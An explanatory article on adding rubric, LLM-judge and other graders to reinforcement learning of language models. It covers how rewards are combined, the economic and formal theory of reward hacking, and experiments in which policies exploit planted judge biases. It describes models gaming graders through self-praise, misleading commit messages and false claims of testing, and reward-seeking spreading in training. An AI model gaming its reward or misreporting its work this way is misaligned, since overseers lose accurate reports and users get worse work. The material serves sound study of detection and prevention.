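# Adding graders for unmeasured qualities in AI training, and how models game them

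## Rewards that miss part of the work, and the graders added to cover the rest

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what the model produces and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of language models rely on it most for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. These checks score only the result, so developers add graders for other qualities, such as readable code, honest reporting and brevity. A grader is anything that scores a response for training, whether a test suite, a formula or another language model. An added grader sometimes restores the neglected quality, but sometimes the model learns to raise the new score without improving the quality, or while making it worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

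The gap is easy to see in coding agents, which are language models that read a code repository, edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training setup, in which each attempt earns 1 if the finished code passes the tests and 0 if it does not. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building training tasks out of existing code, uses test results this way, without a learned grader.

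Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a customer picks 29 February. One patch corrects three lines in the module that handles dates. Another copies the whole module into the booking code and corrects only the copy, leaving the original wrong. The tests run only the booking page, so both patches pass and receive a reward of 1. But they differ in maintainability, which *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes as how well code can be modified and extended over time. After the second patch, the next programmer who works on dates has to discover that there are two modules and work out which one is right. Economists have a theory of this problem for employees who have several duties and whose pay is tied to one of them. Cognition, a company that trains coding agents, calls careless machine-written code "AI slop".

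### How scores change behaviour

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters. One widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025) used in *DeepSeek-R1* to train models on math and programming problems. One round of GRPO has four steps.

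1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question.
2. The graders turn each response into one number, its reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less so. A cap on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the change small.

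The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains advantage as how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same prompt, so a reward matters only by how far it is from that average.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix the 29 February bug: the short fix, the copied module, a tidy patch in the right place that miscounts leap years, and a copied module with the same miscount. They score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the tests. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the short fix and the copied module equally.

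That calculation gives passing patches the same advantage whether or not they copy code, so how often copying is reinforced depends on what the policy already tends to write. If copying a module is the easier way to pass, more of the passing attempts will contain copies, and training will reinforce them. If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however much the patches differ.

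### Four kinds of added grader

Most graders that developers add are of four kinds. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) marks each criterion met or not met. An LLM judge can also give a single score for a whole quality, such as rating a response's honesty from 1 to 10. A program analyzer uses fixed rules to score source code on its number of style violations, the amount of duplicated code, and the number of branches in a function. A length penalty is a formula based on the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

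In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a single overall rating holistic and a yes-or-no criterion atomic. Some judges do far more than read the response. Dong and colleagues give their judge the repository, the test logs and every attempt at the task. It can run its own checks before it ranks the passing patches on five points, including whether a patch changes more than it needs to and whether it follows the conventions of the surrounding code.

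Rubric rewards usually follow a formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and sort them into categories with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give faults negative weights, and a response earns the weight's absolute value when the judge finds the fault absent.

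With those categories, a small rubric for the maintainability of the booking patch might have four criteria:

- corrects the function that contains the fault (essential, 1.0)
- leaves unrelated files alone (important, 0.7)
- explains the change in the commit message (optional, 0.3)
- avoids duplicating existing code (pitfall, 0.9)

The total weight is 2.9. If the copied module comes with a clear commit message and touches no unrelated file, it meets two criteria worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, and its reward is 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. The short fix has no commit message but meets the other three criteria, so its reward is 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90.

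Each kind of grader has its own weakness. A program analyzer takes little compute and always gives the same code the same score, but it can score an empty file well because the file has no style violations or duplicated lines. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, treats rewards from program analysis as a separate category. LLM judges can assess qualities that no fixed rule captures, but they can be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a tradeoff among three properties: how easily a grader can produce scores at training scale, how much of the user's intent the scores reflect, and how well they hold up as the policy gets better at exploiting them. According to the paper, tests are easy to run at training scale and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. LLM judges are also easy to run at that scale and capture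 more, but they are easier to exploit. Expert human review captures intent well and is hard to game, but it is too slow for training. These differences are a reason to use several graders together, though they don't settle how to combine them.

### Combining graders into one reward

GRPO needs a single number per response, so the training program has to merge the scores into a reward mixture. The simplest is a weighted sum, *r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …. DeepSeek-AI used one for an early model, adding an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. That model's reasoning mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI added a third term for its successor, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.

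A gate instead counts one score only if another has reached a threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write it as a rule that leaves *r*ₖ unchanged when *r*ₗ ≥ *t* and sets *r*ₖ to zero otherwise. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, calls the usual case a "correctness gate", where the other rewards count only if the answer is right.

The four booking patches show the difference, assuming that the tidy but wrong patch meets all four rubric criteria and that the copied and wrong patch scores 0.34, the same as the copied module that works. The gate in the last column gives the same reward as the sum beside it, but only to patches that pass.

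| Attempt | Tests | Rubric | Tests + rubric | Tests + 2 × rubric | Gate on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Copied module | 1 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Tidy but wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Copied and wrong | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0 |

With equal weights, the rubric works as its designers hoped, raising the short fix's advantage from +1 to +1.33 and lowering the copied module's from +1 to +0.35. If the code were still messy, a developer might well double the rubric's weight, which would make the group average 1.79. The tidy but wrong patch would score 2.00, so training would make it more probable. The copied module works but would score 1.69, so training would make it less probable. Under the gate the average is 1.12, and both working patches score above average at either weight.

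Equal weights are not entirely safe either. On a hard task, all the attempts may fail. Because GRPO compares attempts only with one another, the sum then reinforces the tidiest failure. The gate gives every failed attempt zero, so the policy learns nothing from that task, which wastes the computation but does not reinforce bad behavior.

Within a rubric, too, credit on some criteria can compensate for failure on others. The copied module left the original fault in place but still earned a third of the available credit, for a commit message and untouched files. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes sorting the criteria into groups and counting a group only if every criterion in it holds. Putting all four booking criteria into one group would reduce the copied module's score to zero. It would do the same to the short fix, which lacks a commit message, so the choice of groups matters.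 *CARE* (2026) instead marks certain criteria as vetoes and multiplies the reward by their scores, so that one violation reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, blends an answer score and a rubric score with weights α and 1 − α, and applies a veto for confirmed pitfalls.

Dong and colleagues use a judge's quality ranking to redistribute credit among passing patches without changing the total, so a failed patch gains nothing from looking neat. If two patches pass with an advantage of 0.5 each, and the ranking gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33.

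Penalties and constraints are the other common forms. A penalty subtracts from the reward. For example, if it takes off 0.1 per thousand tokens, a passing response of 3,000 tokens scores 0.7 instead of 1. This is a weighted sum with a negative weight, so it has the same risk: a policy can increase its reward by giving up some correctness for a large enough reduction in length. A constraint sets a limit, such as requiring the highest pass rate achievable while responses average under 2,000 tokens. Once the policy is within the limit, shortening responses further doesn't increase its reward. Training programs often implement a constraint as a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when it complies. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) list weighted sums and constraints among the forms in current use, along with normalization, which rescales each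 grader's scores within the group before adding them. They observe that developers tune the choice for each project, assuming that some setting will work.

### Restoration, false credit and displacement

If a developer adds the maintainability rubric and the average rubric score rises from 0.34 to 0.90 during training, at least three things could explain the increase.

The policy may have stopped copying modules and started fixing faults where they are. We call this restoration if the neglected quality improves on a measure that training did not use and other qualities do not decline.

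Or the policy may still copy modules but start writing commit messages that say the patch "reuses the existing date logic", and the judge accepts the claim without checking it. This is false credit, where a grader marks a quality as present when it is not.

The remaining possibility is displacement, in which the graded quality improves but an ungraded one gets worse. Here the copies really are gone, but to keep its patches small, the policy has also stopped checking for invalid dates, which neither the tests nor the rubric covers.

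False credit and displacement are both forms of reward hacking, and both fit the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues that Li and colleagues use. *J* is a policy's average score under the training reward, and *J*\* is its average under the true objective. The reward is hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ has *J*(π) < *J*(π′) but *J*\*(π) > *J*\*(π′), meaning that the reward and the true objective rank them in opposite orders. The definition does not distinguish false credit from displacement, but they need different remedies. A more accurate judge would catch the misleading commit messages but not the missing date checks, because no criterion mentions date checks.

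The training score is 0.90 in all three cases because it includes the judge's mistakes and omits whatever the rubric omits. High judge accuracy before training helps less than one might expect, since GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average, even when the high score is an error. A mistake that the judge makes on one response in twenty at the start can become common if the policy learns to produce the kind of response that triggers it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the training judge and the rubric.

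To find false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues score the same responses against the same rubrics twice, once with the training judge, whose scores the policy learns from, and once with a reference panel of three strong models from different families that plays no part in training. Only the judge changes, so any gap between the two scores comes from judging. To look for faults in the rubric, they compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that are given only the responses. If the judges with the rubric prefer the trained policy and those without it prefer the untrained one, the rubric probably leaves out something important.

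Displacement is harder to establish, because somebody has to think of measuring the quality that suffered. For medical advice, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps a set of physician-written criteria out of training and uses the same judge for these and the training criteria, so that a gap between the scores reflects what the criteria cover rather than who applied them. For code, a measure can come from later work on it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* studies pairs of successive changes in which the second builds on the first. A comparison run without the added grader is also necessary. If date checks disappear in both runs, the grader did not cause the loss. A claim of restoration needs all of this evidence, and it covers only the qualities that someone measured.

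Each kind of evidence has its own limits. Li and colleagues prove theorems about a simplified policy with two graders and three possible actions, but real training may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Experimenters can plant a known flaw in a grader and watch for when the policy starts to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by giving LLM judges deliberate biases, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Training runs with ordinary graders and outside judges show what natural flaws do, to the extent that the outside judges are right. Experiments that change only the rubric or the mixture, with the data and training algorithm fixed, give the best evidence about causes, but they usually use fairly small models. Companies can report on much larger models and on real users, but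 their reports may lack a comparison run, and they choose which findings to publish.

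## What theory predicts when another measure is added

### Paying for one duty among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the economic theory of employees with several duties. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking. A footnote adds that teachers may also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she raised her performance rating by giving students the answers.

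In the model, an employee divides effort among tasks at a personal cost. The employer sees only noisy measures of the work and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of each measure. The employee adds effort to a task until the extra pay from a little more effort equals the extra cost.

Suppose a worker finds an extra hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The worker will then put all their effort into whichever task pays more, so an employer who needs both tasks done has to pay the same rate for each. But if nobody can measure one of the tasks, its rate is zero. The other rate then has to be zero as well, and the employer can only pay a fixed wage.

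Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this result for a home-remodeling contractor. They assume that the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, and that the contractor will do some work without any incentive. The best contract then has no bonus for the measured part, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They offer this as a reason remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive.

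The conclusion is milder when the tasks compete only partly. If the employer can measure the first task without noise and cannot measure the second at all, the best pay rate for the first is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which work on the second task raises the cost of further work on that same task. If *B*₁ = *B*₂ = 1 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = 0.6, the best rate is 0.4 instead of 1. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a ratio of −0.5 raises the best rate to 1.5.

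Rewarding test results makes code worse in the copied-module example, but the theory does not imply that it always will. If a policy finds bugs more easily in code made of small, clear functions, the same reward will favor clear code too.

A fixed wage would correspond to not training on tests at all, which few developers would accept. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention two other responses. Factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, which resembles adding a grader. Employers who can't measure performance well often restrict what employees may do, and a rule that rejects any patch that edits the test files is a similar restriction.

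### What a model has instead of effort

A language model doesn't get tired, so training has no literal counterpart to limited effort. If a policy could improve every quality freely, rewarding one wouldn't hold back the others. But several other limits can create the same tradeoff.

The most direct limit is length. A response or a working session has a maximum number of tokens, so tokens used to explain a patch are not available for testing it. A length penalty tightens this limit. Capacity is another limit, because a model has a finite number of parameters and a small model may not be able to do everything well.

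Even when one response could satisfy every grader, the graders' gradients may conflict. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises a reward fastest. All behaviors share the same parameters, so when two graders' gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step along one gradient lowers the other score. In GRPO, advantages within a group of responses sum to zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so adding a second grader redistributes credit among the responses without increasing the overall amount.

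The employee in the economic model also dislikes risk, unlike a policy, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion isn't essential. They can get the same incentives from a version in which the measure has no random error but the employee can manipulate it, wasting resources in the process. That version fits a policy that uses tokens to impress a judge.

A policy differs from an employee in how its behavior changes. An employee can read the contract and work out in advance which actions will earn more, but a policy changes through the responses it samples, so training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries. The economic model describes where optimization would end up if it ran to completion, and a training run may stop long before that. Noise also has a different effect in training, where a judge's random errors tend to average out over many samples but the policy can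 learn to exploit a systematic error. Finally, an employee on a fixed wage goes on working, whereas a constant reward leaves a policy's existing behavior unchanged.

### A worked example with a flawed judge

Whether an extra measure helps depends on what it responds to. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, risk and distortion. Risk is the random noise in a measure. Distortion is the mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise what the employer values.

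This example uses invented numbers to isolate distortion. A policy splits ten units of a limited resource, such as tokens, among correctness *t*, real quality *q* and surface polish *s*. Each has diminishing returns. The true value of the work is √*t* + √*q*, so polish adds nothing.

If the reward comes from tests alone, it is √*t*, so the policy puts all ten units into correctness and the true value is √10, or 3.16. A developer then adds an LLM judge that is meant to score quality but also responds to polish. The reward becomes √*t* + √*q* + β√*s*, where β is how strongly polish is rewarded. The policy gets the most reward by dividing its units among correctness, quality and polish in the ratio 1 : 1 : β².

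| Reward | Units for *t*, *q*, *s* | Distortion angle | True value | Reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 10, 0, 0 | 45° | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Judge added, β = 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0° | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Judge added, β = 1 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 35° | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| Judge added, β = √2 | 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 45° | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| Judge added, β = 2 | 1.7, 1.7, 6.7 | 55° | 2.58 | 7.75 |

The angle in the table measures distortion. It is the angle between two vectors that list how much each activity counts, one for the true value and one for the reward. The true value's vector is (1, 1, 0). The reward's vector is (1, 0, 0) for tests alone and (1, 1, β) for tests plus the judge. In this example, the true value equals 4.47 times the cosine of the angle. Tests alone are 45° off because they ignore quality, so adding the judge helps as long as the combined reward is less than 45° off.

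A judge that polish can fool may therefore still be worth adding. At β = 1 the policy wastes a third of its resources on polish, yet the work is better than under tests alone, while at β = 2 it is worse. The reward doesn't show whether adding the judge helped. If a policy starts with all ten units in correctness, its reward rises from 3.16 to 5.48 at β = 1 and from 3.16 to 7.75 at β = 2, so the harmful case looks more successful.

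Even with the perfect judge, correctness falls from ten units to five. Total value rises because the first units of quality are worth more than the last units of correctness. The result would still not count as restoration, since correctness has fallen. A developer has to decide whether that trade is acceptable.

A smaller weight can make a poor judge useful. If the developer multiplies the judge's whole score by *w*, the best weight in this example is 1 / (1 + β²). At β = 2 that is 0.2, and the true value rises to 3.46. Increasing the weight to 0.5 returns the true value to 3.16, the same as without the judge, and the full weight of 1 lowers it to 2.58. The maximum reward increases with each increase in weight. Choosing the right weight requires knowing β, and a developer who knew exactly how polish misled the judge could probably correct the judge instead. Standardization complicates the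 choice further, because dividing scores by their standard deviation changes how much a penalty counts.

### Whether a proxy can be safe from hacking

A proxy for the true objective is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from that objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) prove that this is almost never possible when the comparison covers all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions. A pair of rewards can then be unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

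The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Unless the expected rewards under two reward functions rise and fall together, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

A simplified booking example shows this with three possible responses. The short fix has a true value of 1, the copied module 0.5 and a broken patch 0. Tests score them 1, 1 and 0, so the tests never score a worse patch above a better one. But compare two policies:

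- One writes the short fix half the time and the broken patch half the time. Its average test score is 0.5, and its average true value is 0.5.
- The other writes the copied module 60% of the time and the broken patch 40% of the time. Its average test score is 0.6, and its average true value is 0.3.

The policy that does worse work gets the higher test score. If every policy had to give the same response each time, no such reversal would occur among these three. This matches the exception in the theorem. Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones. Language models sample their responses and training adjusts the probabilities gradually, so the exception offers little protection in practice.

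Adding graders doesn't avoid the theorem, because a weighted sum or a gate still assigns each response one number, and that number is a proxy like any other. Leaving terms out doesn't help much either. Skalse and colleagues found that a narrower reward, or one that ignores fine distinctions, is usually still hackable.

However, the theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. By its standard, every mixture in the worked example except the one at β = 0 is hackable, even the one at β = 1, which improves the work. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer wants to know. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy's behavior, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base is the policy trained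 on tests alone, training on the mixture at β = 2 produces reward hacking, while training at β = 1 does not.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model (a model trained to predict which response people prefer) in place of the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimized policies against those proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

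"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fitted simple curves to the rise and fall of the true score as a policy is optimized against a proxy. For best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the true score follows *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the initial policy (KL divergence), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Larger proxy models trained on more data delayed the decline and raised the peak. The experiments predate the current use of rubrics and agentic judges and optimized against one learned grader at a time, so the curves do not predict when a particular reward mixture will peak. The paper remains the standard demonstration that an imperfect reward can be useful early in training and harmful later.

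A grader's average accuracy is a poor predictor of where that peak will be. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors matter most among the responses that the grader scores highest. In the usual formulation, a policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from its initial version. The ideal result multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(*r*/τ), where *r* is its reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With τ = 0.1, a response that scores 1.0 gains a factor of about 150 over one that scores 0.5. The trained policy therefore rarely writes bad or terrible responses, so a grader that confuses the two does little damage. But confusing superb responses with merely impressive ones affects much of what the policy writes.

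Suppose best-of-*n* sampling uses a judge that is right about 99% of responses but gives the other 1% a top score they don't deserve. The chance of drawing at least one of these bad responses rises from 1% with one sample to 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. If one is drawn, it will be selected unless a good response also gets the top score.

*Chasing the Tail* proposes rubrics as a remedy. The initial policy rarely produces high-scoring examples, so the method takes them from other sources, and a language model uses them to write a rubric for each prompt. The paper argues that such rubrics generalize well to responses from elsewhere because they are designed to ignore irrelevant features, and it reports that the method is highly effective in training. A rubric removes some of the quirks that a learned reward model picks up, but the LLM judge that applies the criteria can still give false credit.

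This argument implies that an extra grader is more useful when its criteria separate the best responses from one another. For example, if every patch near the top of the scale already has a commit message, a criterion for commit messages doesn't change how those patches rank, but a check for duplicated code may change their ranking a great deal.

### Traits that spread with the reward

The theories so far compare policies before and after optimization. Another line of work follows particular traits through training, including traits that no grader scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes the basic idea in its behavioral selection model, in which training selects for a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. The outcome also depends on how common the pattern was at the start.

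*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) quantifies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest version, the change that selection causes in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reinforcement takes the place of reproduction. The paper trains a small simulated policy with GRPO, rewarding actions for their quality. The actions also have a trait that correlates with quality but is not part of the reward. Only the strength of that correlation and the trait's initial frequency vary across runs. The trait spreads when the correlation is positive and declines when it is negative, and the equation closely matches the curves. Every term can be computed exactly for such a small policy. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

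Suppose, for example, that the four booking patches are equally likely and that each one's probability changes in proportion to its advantage. The pressure on a trait is then the sum of the advantages of the patches that have it, divided by four.

| Reward | Pressure toward passing tests | Pressure toward copying modules |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | +0.50 | 0 |
| Tests + rubric | +0.42 | −0.27 |
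| Tests + 2 × rubric | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Gate on tests | +0.47 | −0.12 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern applies here even though the calculation includes no penalty for effort. Giving the rubric more weight makes copying decline faster but weakens the pressure to pass tests. The gate keeps nearly all of the pressure toward correctness but discourages copying less. The same calculation explains displacement. Date checks become rarer if they make patches longer and the judge prefers short patches.

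Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, extends this approach to large training runs. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report verifying it across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments over tricks that work in only one. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model can reason about what the grader rewards and supply it on any task.

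The blog post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen with another, much simpler model. It divides attempts into two kinds, those that use reasoning about the reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each approach improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it. On a single task, reasoning about the reward can become dominant if it starts out more effective or improves faster. With many tasks, practice on one carries over to others. If reasoning about the reward has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, it becomes dominant when the tasks are varied enough, even if it is rare at first.

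The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in one way does nothing for the other. A reader of the post raised a more basic difficulty, which is that arithmetic also transfers across tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Variety favors general strategies, and many of those are what developers want. The evidence from trained language models is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3.

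The prediction is about varied training environments, not several graders scoring one response, but its logic may also apply to adding graders. Suppose a developer in the worked example replaces the judge at β = 2 with the average of four judges, each susceptible to a different kind of polish. Each kind now raises only one of the four scores, so it has less effect on the average. The policy spreads its effort over all four kinds, and the true value rises from 2.58 to 3.65, which is higher than under tests alone. If all four judges respond to the same polish, the average behaves like a single judge, and the true value stays at 2.58.

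Adding graders should therefore make narrow tricks less rewarding and leave two general strategies. One is doing good work, which satisfies any reasonable grader. The other is learning what graders tend to reward and faking it, for instance by stating confidently that every edge case has been tested. Faking would be more likely to win if the graders make the same mistakes. LLM judges built on the same underlying model probably share many mistakes, so a panel of them may offer much less protection than the same number of independent judges. A test suite and an LLM judge have fewer mistakes in common, so a policy has fewer ways to get credit from both without doing the work.

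## Experiments in which the grader's flaw is known

In an ordinary training run, nobody observes the true quality of the responses, so a rise in an LLM judge's scores may reflect better responses or undeserved credit. Most judges also have several biases, so even an obvious case of hacking is hard to trace to one cause. To get around these problems, some researchers plant a flaw in the grader, so they know which responses get undeserved credit. Others treat a strong model's scores as the true standard and train policies against weaker judges that imitate that model.

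### A judge with a planted preference

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training setup with two LLM judges. One applies the rubric and gives a score between 0 and 1, called the clean score. The other looks only for a planted feature, such as a certain phrase, and returns 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not. The policy trains on

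reward = clean score + 0.5 × feature

A mediocre response with a clean score of 0.5 that includes the feature therefore earns as much as a perfect response without it. The setup records both scores, so the researchers can tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which has medical questions with rubrics. Each run planted one of four features:

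- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench
- **Tone:** blessings and other warm closing phrases
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections

The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight runs. In those six, the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off.

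| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (training step) | Range of estimates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | | |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
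| HealthBench | Format | none | | |

The onset is the step at which the feature has become common, both among all responses and among the highest-scoring ones. Any cutoff for "common" is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 combinations of cutoffs and used the step that came up most often. Among all responses, the feature counted as common once between 16% and 24% of them contained it, depending on the cutoff. The clean score may start to fall before or after the onset, which is based only on how common the feature is.

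The damage varied widely by bonus. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean score alone. With the lexical bonus added, the trained model scored 44.4, with the tone bonus 43.2, and with the self-praise bonus 36.1. The lexical and tone bonuses therefore removed most of the gain from training but left the model slightly better than it started, while the self-praise bonus made it worse. Only the self-praise run would count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the trained policy with the base policy.

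The VerInstruct runs did worse. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. The lexical and format runs both ended at 27.3 and the self-praise run at 23.7, all below the starting point.

A general benchmark could easily have missed this. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM evaluator compares pairs of answers, the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained policy. The researchers suspect that the evaluator shares some of the biased judge's preferences.

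The clean score is itself only a stand-in for quality, because it also comes from an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095, a small enough difference for the clean score to show large declines.

Knowing when hacking began also lets researchers test methods for detecting it. The researchers built an LLM agent that reads training logs without seeing the clean scores or the planted feature. It detected the hacking in all six runs and placed the onset within 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs where it occurred. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when nearly all later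 responses have it and earlier ones don't.

### Why the policy finds some flaws sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature is associated with good answers early in training. The researchers took responses from the first 60 steps and counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as successes. They divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in a failed one. If 20% of successes and 10% of failures contained it, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in failures.

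Within each dataset, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. This fits the account in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, in which rewarding quality also makes the traits that tend to accompany it more common. Self-praise had an odds ratio of just over 0.5 on both datasets, so the clean score discouraged it and the bonus had to outweigh that effect.

But each dataset had only three exploited runs, and a further test gives only partial support. The researchers repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They conclude that the relationship holds at every bonus size, but at both of these sizes the format feature had the higher odds ratio and a much later onset. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, its odds ratio was 0.88 and its onset was step 316, compared with 0.79 and step 133 for the lexical feature. The difference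 in datasets may explain the reversal, but the odds ratio is clearly not the only factor.

The difficulty of producing a feature also matters. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 100% of attempts for lexical, 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. Format was also the slowest to spread once the policy had found it. The share of responses with the required structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The "feel free" closing went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus made the spread start earlier in both runs but did little to speed it up for the harder feature.

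In the two runs without hacking, the planted feature was rare for the task. One was a warm closing in instruction following, and the other was a rigid structure in medical answers. If one response in a thousand ends with a blessing, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain one for GRPO to reinforce. The researchers think the policy would have found both features with much longer training, but they have not tested this.

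### From planted flaws to natural ones

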